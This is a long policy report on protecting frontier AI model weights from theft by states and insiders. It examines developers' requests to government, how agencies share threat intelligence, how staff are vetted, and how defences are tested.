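Several of these measures match what RAND recommended later that month for its higher security levels. The first measure relies on confidential computing, which RAND judged not yet ready for production. OpenAI also considered it unproven and noted that similar protections on ordinary processors had turned out to have flaws.

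OpenAI wrote that the measures would need research, investment and commitment, but it did not say who should pay. In the post, it named government as a partner alongside industry and researchers but gave it no task of its own. The company offered grants to people developing AI for cyber defence. A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlined how the company protected its research supercomputers.

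### Four kinds of request

AI developers asked government for four kinds of help: information about attackers, services such as testing or writing standards, public money or research, and rules that bind all competitors. The table lists their requests about weight security by kind, along with related requests for research and testing.

| Source | Information | Services | Money or research | Binding rules | Offered in return |
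|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Threat intelligence exchange with a regulator | None | None for security | Licences for powerful models and AI data centres | Help with designing and enforcing licences |
| OpenAI, June 2023 | None | None | None | Licences that could require state-of-the-art security | Voluntary commitments on testing and other matters, but not on weight security |
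| Anthropic, July 2023 | Sharing through a sub-sector of IT | A NIST standard for model development | None | Purchasing rules, then perhaps regulation | Early adoption of the practices it recommended |
| Amodei, July 2023 | None | Government leadership in national security capability testing | Funding for the science of measuring AI | Mandatory cybersecurity standards | Recommended practices shared with government and other labs |
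| OpenAI, March 2024 | None | Expert meetings on cyber threats | Testbeds for those threats | None | Its own risk assessments |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | None | None | A general call for investment | None | Grants and published designs |

In these texts, no company asked for the services that RAND's findings suggest only government can fully provide, such as help from counterintelligence agencies in vetting staff or government hackers to test its defences. Much of the later programme for government help therefore did not begin as a public request from these companies. The texts do not establish why. The companies may have preferred to discuss such help in private, since a public request would advertise a weakness. They may also have been reluctant to let agencies see their staff files and networks.

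In 2023, AI developers asked government for rules more often than for anything else. All three companies accepted that government might one day require them to meet security standards, although only Amodei said so without qualification. Such acceptance is unusual, and critics quickly offered an explanation for it.

### Did the companies want to shift costs or exclude rivals?

These texts give little sign that AI developers wanted taxpayers to pay for protecting their property. Amodei asked for money for NIST and for the proposed National AI Research Resource, a public facility that could fund work on testing, but none of it would have paid for Anthropic's own security. Requests for intelligence about attackers did amount to requests for a modest subsidy, because that intelligence costs the government money and is valuable to the companies that receive it. The one very expensive proposal,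 Nevo's government-owned data centres, came from a think tank in 2025.

The suspicion about rivals is better founded. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* warned that licensing creates barriers that could protect established companies from competition, and noted that Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on AI governance. Licensing costs such as lawyers, auditors and a security team barely depend on a company's size, so a large company can spread them over far more revenue.

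RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people. VentureBeat put Anthropic's entire staff at roughly 300 in late 2023, so a law requiring SL4 then would have forced Anthropic to assign the equivalent of a third of its workforce to security. Microsoft could have staffed a team that size with a tiny fraction of its employees.

Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the data centre licence, because it ran the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models. Microsoft expected several licensed providers to compete for developers' business, and said that a developer could qualify to run its own data centre. These options would keep developers from depending on one supplier, but would not reduce the cost of qualifying.

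Microsoft proposed that the most capable models run only in licensed data centres. This would in effect have prohibited developers from releasing those models openly, because nobody can confine published weights to licensed sites. Meta, which published Llama 2 two months after the proposal, had more to lose from such a rule than Microsoft or OpenAI.

The companies mainly proposed limiting the rules to the most capable models. OpenAI asked for careful limits so that all developers could compete fairly. In 2024 it suggested requiring catastrophic risk assessments only for models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, because an assessment could use up much of a small developer's budget. Such limits protect most start-ups, but a company would face the full cost of the rules just as it was about to catch up with the leaders.

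Competition provides a stronger argument for binding rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that strong security costs each of two equal rivals $50 million a year, saves each $20 million in expected losses, and spares the public much greater harm. A company that buys it alone falls $30 million a year behind its rival. If the law requires both to buy it, both bear the same net cost and neither falls behind. A company could therefore sincerely want a rule that raised its own costs.

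This argument holds only if the rule burdens rivals about equally relative to their size and someone checks that they comply. It also applies only to companies subject to the law. Amodei argued that controls on the supply chain would preserve America's lead over foreign competitors, giving it room to impose strict standards at home. He also conceded that rigorous safety testing might substantially slow AI development, which would affect his own company too.

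Motives are hard to establish from public statements. Clinton told VentureBeat that Anthropic cared more about keeping powerful technology from bad actors than about protecting its intellectual property, but a company can want both. Not every executive kept calling for rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman, in his first congressional testimony since May 2023, stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down. This was a marked change of emphasis from his earlier support for licensing, though not strictly a contradiction. A rule is better judged by its design, especially whom it exempts and whether it allows open release, than by its supporters' motives.

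### Anthropic's request in 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic had turned its suggestion of eventual regulation into a detailed proposal for law. The Miami Herald reported that Amodei wanted mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models, while President Trump had just chosen a voluntary approach. Anthropic's framework of that month (Anthropic, 2026) proposed requiring covered developers to maintain a security programme that protects weights, training systems and internal development processes from both outsiders and insiders, with defences proportionate to the harm a breach could cause.

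Developers would describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would test their own defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they had found and whether they had fixed them. A developer would have 15 days from discovering the theft of a covered model's weights to report it. Anthropic also asked for legal protection for companies that share threat intelligence, and for trials of security red-teaming run by government agencies or jointly with them. Such red-teaming is one of the services missing from the 2023 and 2024 texts.

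Anthropic's framework omits two-party control, purchasing rules and the critical-infrastructure designation for AI labs. Anthropic had earlier recommended particular practices, but the framework instead requires a result and lets each company decide how to achieve it. Its security provisions include no request for public money.

The framework also partly addresses the objection about rivals by exempting smaller developers. It covers only those that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company below both financial thresholds would be exempt however capable its model, so a thief could target a powerful model whose developer has no legal duty to protect it.

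Open release remained disputed. In July 2026, Amodei denied that Anthropic supported a ban on open-weight models, Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic’s Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing*. The framework's security provisions are consistent with his denial, since the duty to report stolen weights applies only to unauthorised copying. But the power to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe could still prevent some open releases.

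Anthropic was less exact about how government would enforce good security. The framework provides civil penalties for developers that skip required evaluations, publish no safety framework, fail to report incidents or materially misrepresent their compliance. It does not include weak security among the grounds for a penalty or name a class of attacker that the defences must withstand. A company would therefore face a clearer penalty for lying about its security than for having security too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service.

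## Sharing threat intelligence with AI developers

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, what they want and how they work. An AI company can collect some of it from its own networks, but usually only after an attacker has reached them. Intelligence agencies can sometimes watch attackers directly, by intercepting communications, recruiting agents or tracking one hacking group across many victims. Anthropic wanted more of this information when it proposed in July 2023 that government treat AI labs as critical infrastructure.

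"Sharing intelligence" can mean sending technical indicators of an attack, warning that a particular company or employee is a target, or giving classified briefings on a state's aims and methods. These help against different attackers and carry different risks for the agency that provides them.

### What an agency can tell a developer

A technical indicator is a trace that an attack leaves, such as the internet address of a hacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A company loads indicators into its monitoring software, which automatically checks traffic and files for them, so nobody at the company needs to know who the attacker is. Indicators work against attackers who reuse their tools, as criminal groups and state hackers in routine operations often do (OC3 and OC4 on RAND's scale). They do little against a state's top-priority operations (OC5), which have the resources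 to use tools nobody has seen before. They also go out of date quickly, because attackers can rent new servers cheaply.

A targeted warning identifies a specific victim. For example, an agency might warn a company that a foreign intelligence service plans to approach a certain engineer or has an administrator's password. The company can then speak to the engineer first or change the password. Such warnings help most against organised groups, from crime syndicates to states, because these groups have to plan and communicate before they act, which gives an agency something to intercept. The warnings are especially valuable against bribery and planted job candidates, which leave few traces on a company's machines. But if an employee decides alone to copy the weights, an agency may have nothing to detect until the employee looks for a buyer.

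A classified briefing might cover what a state wants from AI companies, how it recruits insiders and what equipment it can tamper with, even when no attack is under way. Such a briefing is most useful against OC4 and OC5, because it can influence slow and expensive decisions such as where to build a data centre and which hardware makers to trust. It would also give companies some knowledge of the many state attacks that, according to RAND's experts, never become public.

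*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, recalls two incidents that call for different kinds of threat intelligence. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI designs. Indicators from that break-in could have helped other developers check for the same intruder. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. A list of hostile internet addresses would probably not help a company catch an employee who already has access, but a warning about the employee's outside contacts might.

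### How the information travels

Companies in one sector can exchange threat information through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). A member that spots an attack sends the indicators to the centre, where staff typically remove the victim's name, add what they know from other members or from government, and send the result to all members. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group said an AI-focused ISAC might be appropriate, according to CSET in 2025. The Cipher Brief piece described this a little more strongly, as an endorsement. An ISAC is well suited to sharing indicators but less suited to warnings about particular victims, because there are so few frontier developers that members could often guess whose name the staff had removed.

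CSET also suggested that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA announced in 2021, could do more to share intelligence. The collaborative had already run discussion-based exercises on AI cyber incidents. CSET added that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six leading AI companies, could circulate information among its members and give national security agencies a single point of contact.

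The FBI or CISA can instead warn a company directly. When an investigator or intelligence officer learns that the company is a target, the agency that owns the information approves a version for release, and an official passes it to someone responsible at the company. The company then searches its systems and may report what it finds. The recipient needs neither a membership nor a security clearance, but the warning can arrive too late if approval is slow. Long before model weights became a concern, President Obama instructed officials in Executive Order 13636 (2013) to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets and deliver them quickly.

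In late 2023 the director of the NSA set up the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. According to *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research journal The Next Wave, the centre employs AI researchers, network specialists and threat analysts. It is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which the NSA created in 2020 to work with companies. At its AI Threats Information Exchange, companies, academics and agencies compare current and emerging threats. The NSA shares insights, often from classified intelligence, and advises partners on which countermeasures they need and how urgently. Companies contribute knowledge of how they build and run models, and report suspicious activity on their servers.

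The centre's main job is to secure AI in national security systems, such as weapons and classified networks, and in the companies that supply the armed forces, not to guard frontier weights. The exchange began with six categories of threat, including attempts to fool a model and to poison its training data. One category covers any threat to an AI system's confidentiality, which could include weight theft, but its examples mostly concern training data or other information that a model reveals. *The Next Wave* does mention that partners can learn about threats to their networks and their investments in AI. Even so, *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino, recommended that the centre extend its partnerships to frontier developers and to the data centres that hold their weights.

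To receive classified briefings, a company nominates a few employees for security clearance, the government investigates their backgrounds, and an agency briefs those who pass. They can repeat only what the agency allows, so a security chief may have to order an expensive change without telling the engineers why. Rosen and Covino, like the Cipher Brief piece, suggest copying the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative, a programme that gives classified threat briefings to operators of critical infrastructure.

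### Proposals before 2025

Most proposals from 2023 and 2024 supported sharing without specifying who should share with whom. Microsoft's licensing plan of May 2023 was more specific than most because it included ongoing sharing among data centre operators, developers and a regulator. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (October 2024), a collection of staff comments, Vivek Chilukuri called for a new model of "cogovernance, cooperation, and information-sharing" between Washington and leading AI companies. He reasoned that government had less influence over these companies than over its traditional partners. It had run the Manhattan Project's laboratories and was the defence industry's main customer, whereas frontier developers governed themselves and sold mostly to other private companies. He was writing about responsible AI development in general and did not single out theft.

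In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, published by the Hoover Institution in December 2024, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues wrote that governments know how to protect data, keep intruders out of facilities and vet people. "On their good days", governments can also run complex counterintelligence investigations, sometimes across several countries. They added that hostile states can easily find and target data centres, so companies might need a partnership with government to understand the threats. Companies would also look to government to defend the sites actively, which goes well beyond sharing information.

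These are brief passages in a paper mostly about what hostile states might do with advanced AI. When Zelikow and colleagues say that companies lack the threat intelligence government may have, they are discussing how to evaluate dangerous models that an enemy could build, not the theft of closed models. On theft, they wanted more work to assess the threat.

CSET made its case for sharing government intelligence and security expertise in a 2025 blog post, after the period this report covers. It argued that protecting a model from state attackers while large numbers of untrusted people use it might take years, and that agencies could share threat intelligence and good security practices in the meantime. CSET's summary of the 2023 paper *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* starts instead from what future models might do, such as use tools and plan, and from developers' attempts to test for dangerous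 capabilities.

### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

The most detailed official text of the period is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued on 24 October. It classes model weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make a model's capabilities much cheaper for others to recreate, obtain or use. According to the memorandum, foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American AI advances for their own security goals. It lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods they have used.

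President Biden gave agencies several tasks that bear on the threat to developers:

- Within 90 days, the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, had to review the government's intelligence priorities. They had to recommend how to improve the identification of foreign intelligence threats to American AI and related industries such as chipmaking.
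- Within 180 days, ODNI had to work with other departments to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. The departments then had to take appropriate lawful steps to reduce those risks.
- The Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA's AI centre had to publish unclassified guidance, where appropriate, on known AI security weaknesses and threats.
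- The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider, as appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign party access to critical technical artifacts or other proprietary AI knowledge.

The first two tasks would improve what agencies know. Published guidance would reach every developer, but attackers could read it too, so it could not include secret warnings. The memorandum's section on foreign intelligence threats makes it government policy to protect AI intellectual property and to provide "appropriate Government assistance" to organisations outside government where necessary. It does not specify an agency, a deadline or a kind of information, and it does not order any agency to tell a lab that it is a target.

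In its fact sheet, the White House described a firmer promise to developers than the one in the memorandum's published section. It said the memorandum made rivals' operations against the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information". Under the published section, an official who has to choose between warning a company and protecting a source could comply by doing either. The memorandum's classified annex might contain a more explicit order.

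The memorandum also directed the NSA's centre to build classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. These tests would measure a model's capabilities, not whether hackers could get into the lab that made it.

Chilukuri cautioned that carrying out an integrated approach in agencies that often resist reform is much harder than writing it into a memorandum. He expected success to depend on sustained pressure from the top, including from the next administration.

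### A compromised supplier

Suppose an officer in a foreign intelligence service secretly works for the United States. He reports that his service has tampered with updates to a small company's server-management software. A frontier lab uses this software on the machines that store its weights. Only about 20 people in the foreign service know about the operation, so any leak would put the officer in danger.

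The agency could say different things to different people:

| Listener | What the agency could say | What the listener could do |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's cleared security chief | The product, the affected versions, the state responsible and the agency's confidence, but not who reported it | Order urgent changes without giving staff the full reason |
| The lab's engineers | An unclassified note with internet addresses to look for | Search past records and block connections |
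| The supplier | That its updates need checking | Inspect and repair them, unless a planted employee hears first |
| All customers | A public advisory naming the product | Protect themselves, though the attacker can read it too |

A short note is enough for the lab to cut the software's outside connections, change passwords, move the weights to unaffected machines and keep copies of the evidence. The lab cannot search the supplier's network, and it will not know which other companies are at risk. But if the engineers find the tampering themselves, the lab or a security firm can publish the discovery as its own, and everyone else can respond without learning about the officer.

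A sudden response could still expose the source. If the lab removes the software the day after the warning, the foreign service may ask which of the 20 people talked. The agency might therefore ask the lab to wait, or to disguise the change as routine maintenance. This could protect the source's life, but a delay may give the foreign service time to steal weights that the lab cannot recall.

Removing details from the warning also makes it less useful. Suppose the agency thinks the report is 60 per cent likely to be true. If the agency names the product, a 60 per cent chance that the software is compromised justifies replacing it. If the agency says only that one of the lab's 150 suppliers may be compromised, the average chance for each supplier is 0.4 per cent. The lab cannot replace all of them and may reasonably do little.

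A fictional case in The Next Wave shows how the NSA hopes such cooperation would work. In 2027, hackers plan to get past an AI-based firewall at a military base by slowly feeding it misleading data. At first, the NSA's centre has only fragments of intelligence and does not know which product is the target. It then learns from a new report which firewall it is and contacts the maker, already a partner. A cleared company employee joins government specialists to test whether the attack would work. They find a fix, and the company sends it to customers before the attack.

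That story omits most of the difficulties of the supplier case. The company the NSA warns can repair the product itself, and the product protects a military base, so it falls within the centre's mission. Nobody asks the company to delay the repair to protect a source. The story illustrates a workable procedure, but it is fiction written by the centre's own staff, so it isn't evidence of how often the procedure succeeds.

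### Secrecy, speed and trust

Agencies may have to share less to protect their sources, but they seldom have to withhold everything. Although CSET accepted that some intelligence is too sensitive to share, it said agencies can still pass on good practices from their long experience of running secure facilities. This is a sensible way to strengthen defences in general. However, it would not have told the lab in the example which supplier to worry about, so the lab would still have needed a warning with the sensitive details removed.

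An agency also needs to know how valuable the weights are before it can decide whether a warning is worth the risk to its source. The Cipher Brief piece warned that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than US security officials do. It argued that officials should learn about these models from developers before a theft. This is a good argument for sending some information to government, because an agency that underrates a model will be too reluctant to risk a source to protect it.

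Slow security clearances are a more practical obstacle. Zelikow and colleagues pointed out that leading AI companies depend on talent from many countries and would have to negotiate with government over immigration law and security restrictions. In the memorandum, President Biden called for faster clearances where appropriate, but to bring AI specialists into government, not to brief staff at AI companies. A company may need only a few cleared people to receive warnings, and Nevo's 2025 plan would speed up their clearances. But those people would still need engineers without clearances to carry out the response, so agencies would have to write unclassified versions of the warnings even if clearances were immediate.

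Competitors that meet to discuss security may also worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was in force throughout 2023 and 2024, largely addressed this for technical information by letting companies exchange indicators and defensive measures for security purposes without breaking antitrust law. It did not protect price-fixing or the exchange of competitive plans. Two labs could therefore compare malicious files, but it would be legally riskier for them to discuss which unreleased models the thieves wanted and when those models would launch. Anthropic's request in 2026 for legal protection for companies that share threat intelligence suggests that it did not consider the existing protection sufficient.

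Companies might also report their weaknesses and hear little in return. Some later proposals could worsen this imbalance. CNAS (2025), for example, recommended strengthening the flow of information from frontier developers to government so that officials would be more aware of AI risks. A company may also hesitate to describe a break-in if the same officials could later use the report against it.

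Zelikow and colleagues argued that the government body they proposed for evaluating AI threats should not regulate the industry and should protect each company's intellectual property from its competitors. The body would still have to give regulators relevant information. This arrangement could make companies more willing to report attacks, but it would not oblige an agency to give them information in return.

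Rosen and Covino proposed a two-way hub in which ODNI would combine classified threat intelligence with reports from industry and outside testers. Those reports would come through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. ODNI would then send timely threat information to federal agencies and companies at whatever level of classification each could receive. Combining these sources would help detect threats that separate channels miss, since a suspicious login at one lab may mean little until someone compares it with a secret report from abroad. But the hub would also hold information about many companies' weaknesses, so a single breach could expose them all.

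## Government help with vetting staff and testing defences

A company that receives a warning about a foreign intelligence service still has to decide which of its staff to trust and find out whether its defences would withstand an attack. Government can help with both, because its agencies keep records on foreign spies that no employer can consult, and some agencies employ people whose job is to break into well-defended networks.

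### Three kinds of check

An employer's background check relies on information a private company can lawfully obtain. The company, or a firm it hires, confirms a candidate's identity, education and past jobs, searches court records and compares the name with public sanctions lists. These checks can expose a forged degree or a fraud conviction, but they will rarely reveal a tie to a foreign intelligence service, because such ties seldom appear in public records.

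An employer could also ask the government to check staff against official files, as nuclear power plants in the United States already do. Under the Atomic Energy Act, plant operators submit the fingerprints of people who will have unescorted access, and the FBI searches its criminal records. For AI staff, an agency could also search immigration and intelligence files and then advise the company, which would make the final decision. Such a search finds only what some agency already knows, so it would probably miss someone whom a foreign service had recently recruited.

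A security clearance is a government decision that someone may see classified information. Applicants answer a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts and money, and investigators check the answers. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, officials then decide using guidelines known as SEAD-4, which cover factors including foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. A clearance normally requires US citizenship and a job that involves classified material. A company's model weights are not ordinarily classified, so handling them gives an engineer no basis for applying.

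Vetting for security clearances also misses some spies. RAND lists two who passed it: Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI called the most damaging spy in its history. The vetting files can also become a target. RAND notes that a China-based group breached the Office of Personnel Management and accessed tens of millions of clearance questionnaires. An agency that vetted AI staff would hold similar records of their debts, relatives and foreign friends, which would be very useful to anyone hoping to recruit them as spies.

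### What the law lets an employer do

Private employers in the United States may run background checks, but several laws limit how they vet staff. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids them to reject people because of national origin. Immigration law forbids most of them to favour citizens over refugees and many permanent residents in hiring. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

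All three laws make exceptions for security, but these mostly depend on government action. Under Title VII, for example, an employer may refuse to hire someone who has not met a security requirement that a federal programme sets for the job. An AI company cannot create that exception by deciding its own weights are sensitive. A formal federal vetting programme could therefore give companies legal protection that informal advice from an agency would not.

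State law also limits how companies can vet staff. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside firm. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

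Export law, by contrast, gives employers a reason to ask about nationality. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The rule does not cover permanent residents, whatever their family ties. Chip and aerospace companies comply by keeping written plans that set out which employees may see which technology, and they apply for a licence when an employee needs access that the rules would otherwise forbid.

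### The personnel measures in RAND's benchmarks

At SL3, RAND asks for background checks on all employees. Repeated screening of people with access to weights is part of a wider insider-threat programme, in which staff would also learn to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. The company would warn them that it will prosecute tampering with sensitive files, and might have them sign a statement to that effect.

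The case for relying on colleagues comes from a Defense Department study that RAND cites. In almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information out, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only insiders who were caught, and others may have given fewer signs. Still, the study suggests that a company can learn things from daily contact that a check at hiring would miss.

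Reporting works only if staff and managers take the threat seriously. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from Gladstone AI had found minimal security measures at AI developers and casual attitudes among their staff. Edouard Harris of Gladstone also said an insider had described a security official at one lab who seemed not to understand the risk of China stealing technology. These are second-hand accounts of unnamed companies, so they cannot show how common the problem was.

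At SL4, RAND would put anyone with access to the company's internal network or code under a programme like the one the government requires for people who handle classified data. The nuclear-style reliability programme would apply only to those with direct access to weights. Staff would also get instructions for going outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for instance by contacting the FBI if a senior executive is involved.

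RAND also proposes occasional integrity testing, which tries to gauge or encourage honesty. It concedes that nobody knows how well the tests predict behaviour, but justifies them with evidence that some of them deter misconduct. That justification does not extend to using test scores to decide whom to dismiss.

Investors are also scrutinized at SL4, because someone who controls a company's money may be able to press it to relax its security. RAND suggests borrowing the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence, which were written for a different purpose. A company can ask an investment fund where its money comes from but may have trouble verifying the answer. Government records of who backs a foreign fund could help.

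### Who proposed that government supply the checks

RAND's main suggestion on this point is counterintelligence support for the SL4 reliability programme, which it mentions in half a sentence. It does not name an agency, set a budget or say whether the support would consist of searching files, training company investigators or something else. Zelikow and colleagues observed in December 2024 that governments know how to vet people, but they did not propose a programme for doing so.

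Proposals for this help were still brief in early 2025. In a submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) asked government to directly assist the builders, operators and users of advanced AI data centres. The submission mentions personnel screening and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) only once, in a sentence that lists six kinds of help and names no agency or budget.

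Nevo's later plan for the Institute for Progress named CISA and DCSA as the agencies that would develop the screening. He wanted them to balance security against speed of hiring, and cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for exceptions to employment law. He did not say whether federal investigators or the companies would carry out the checks, and he gave no budget for that work.

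Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, went further and called for federal vetting and clearance of everyone who works on high-risk models. This proposal too is one sentence long, and it does not specify who would carry out the investigations or pay for them. Arnold would also create a classification system that treats such models as state secrets. That would remove one obstacle to clearance, since staff would then be handling classified material, but the usual citizenship rule would remain. Unless Congress or the president changed that rule, most foreign staff, whom Arnold does not discuss, would lose access to the models.

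By 2026 the idea had become official policy, at least for companies that wanted the help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI in national security agencies. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The help includes personnel vetting and joint red-team exercises.

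A Just Security article suggests that this arrangement could provide a way around the California rules. The government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive jobs.

If the recommendation is secret, however, the employee might never learn why a promotion fell through, and the company could not tell whether the recommendation was based on a confirmed contact with a spy or on mistaken identity. People who are refused a clearance can usually appeal and get as much explanation as secrecy allows, but someone who fails an informal check would have neither right unless the government created it.

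### A researcher with family in a rival state

Suppose a researcher came to the United States from a rival state ten years ago to do a doctorate. She is now a permanent resident and works at a frontier developer. Her parents still live in her home country, and she visits them every year. The company wants to move her to a team that works directly with its model weights.

The company checks the candidate's background and finds good references and no convictions. A search of government files also finds nothing about her, though an agency may know that her home country's security service has pressured other researchers through their relatives. She cannot get a clearance because she is not a citizen, and the export rule on foreign persons doesn't apply to her because she is a permanent resident. None of these checks settles whether she should have the job.

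RAND points out that an attacker can threaten a target's friends and family, and that states have more means of doing so than criminals. It cites reports that Russia threatened the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers, and that China has coerced exiles around the world on a larger scale than any other country. A staff member's family ties make pressure easier to apply, but they are weak evidence of how that person would respond to it. Other people are vulnerable in different ways, and RAND also mentions two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 on charges of passing military information to China for bribes.

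Barring everyone in her position would exclude many skilled researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a count showing that the share of authors at leading AI conferences with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 38 per cent in five years. If American companies turned these people away, some would go to work for the states whose spies the rule was meant to stop. The Institute for Progress asked for both easier visas for AI specialists and help with personnel screening in the same submission, so it evidently considered the two compatible.

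A rough calculation can compare exclusion with other measures. Rodriguez and Harris report that Nevo doubts any chief executive could be 98 per cent sure of 50 employees, but the calculation assumes that 40 of the 50 people with full access to the weights each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking them. The other ten have close family in a rival state, and each has a 4 per cent chance. These staff numbers and probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent.

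| Policy | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| All 50 keep full access | 70% |
| Exclude the ten with family in a rival state | 55% |
| Better vetting halves everyone's risk | 45% |
| Cut full access to 20 people, in the same proportions | 39% |
| Better vetting and the cut to 20 | 21% |

Exclusion helps least, even though the example assumes that family ties double the risk. Cutting full access removes it from 30 people rather than ten, but those 30 could keep their jobs and work through interfaces that make copying difficult. Some of RAND's experts doubted that such a cut was feasible, and vetting matters more where it isn't. The independence assumption also fails if one state pressures several families at once, which would strengthen the case for watching that threat closely.

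It would be better to match checks to the access each person needs, as Just Security recommends for foreign staff. Most foreign staff would need little more than a check of their immigration status and of official lists, while the few who could move raw weights would face the most rigorous review. That review would consider conduct and continuing contacts, such as regular travel and business or financial ties, and would not treat nationality as decisive. Applying the same tiers to everyone would also help identify risks among American-born staff, such as an engineer with large debts.

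An employee at an AI company needs somewhere to turn if a foreign intelligence service threatens her parents. Nevo's plan calls for clear procedures for AI staff to contact government when they receive threats. If she expects to lose her job for reporting a threat, she has a strong reason to keep quiet, and her silence would give the service the hold over her that it wanted.

A cruder rule caused disruption in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

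### Two kinds of testing

Security red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation, while capability testing measures what a model can do. In 2023 and 2024 people often called both "red-teaming", but in official texts, such as the voluntary commitments of July 2023, the term mostly referred to tests of the model.

NIST asked for public comment on "auditing, evaluating, and red-teaming AI systems" in connection with Executive Order 14110. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, replied with *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024). NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of certain closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. NTIA also mentioned the US AI Safety Institute's plans to test leading models before and after release.

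Think tanks often proposed similar tests of AI models. CNAS (2023) advised frontier developers to assess risks and evaluate their models before training and before release. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* (2024) proposed evaluating models with special attention to their use in weapons. In 2025, CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* suggested that government intelligence could improve such assessments, building on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy Departments.

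Officials need capability tests to judge how much protection a model deserves, and security tests to find out whether it has that protection. A dishonest employee may be able to copy a model in an afternoon even if it refuses every request for help with a weapon. A promise of government "red-teaming" may cover only capability tests.

Capability testing still dominated federal policy in 2026. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. In *Check Before Launch*, Third Way argued that such reviews should be mandatory and complained that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only $15 million to spend.

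### What good testers need

RAND's requirements for testers become much stricter from one level to the next. An accredited outside firm is enough at SL2, but an SL3 team must be able to imitate a serious attacker convincingly. RAND suggests hiring people with long experience finding flaws, such as former members of Google's Project Zero, a group that looks for unknown weaknesses in widely used software.

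The team also needs plenty of money and unusual freedom. It sees the system's design and code, receives an employee's login to test defences against insiders, and can ask for any further access it needs to examine other parts of the defences. This access makes the test more demanding and cheaper, because the testers do not spend months discovering what the company could tell them. They test each independent layer of defence separately, and if one fails, RAND counts the whole system as having failed.

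At SL4, the testers must have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and they examine the building as well as the network. Government is an obvious source of such people, but RAND does not require the testers to be officials. A private firm could hire former officials, but they could not lawfully bring secret tools or current intelligence from their old agencies, so the firm would imitate a leading state less fully than government testers.

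### Who would run and pay for the tests

RAND treats testing as the company's responsibility. The Institute for Progress explicitly requested government help with break-in tests twice in 2025. The first request, in its March list, mentions penetration testing but does not make clear whether officials would do it, pay for it or only advise.

Nevo proposed that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly tests of AI companies' defences. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly, and the testers would also use insiders' credentials to see how well a company could withstand a rogue employee. Nevo does not give a budget for the tests or define which AI systems are "strategically important" enough to need them. He separately proposed that CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation maintain special facilities for testing AI hardware.

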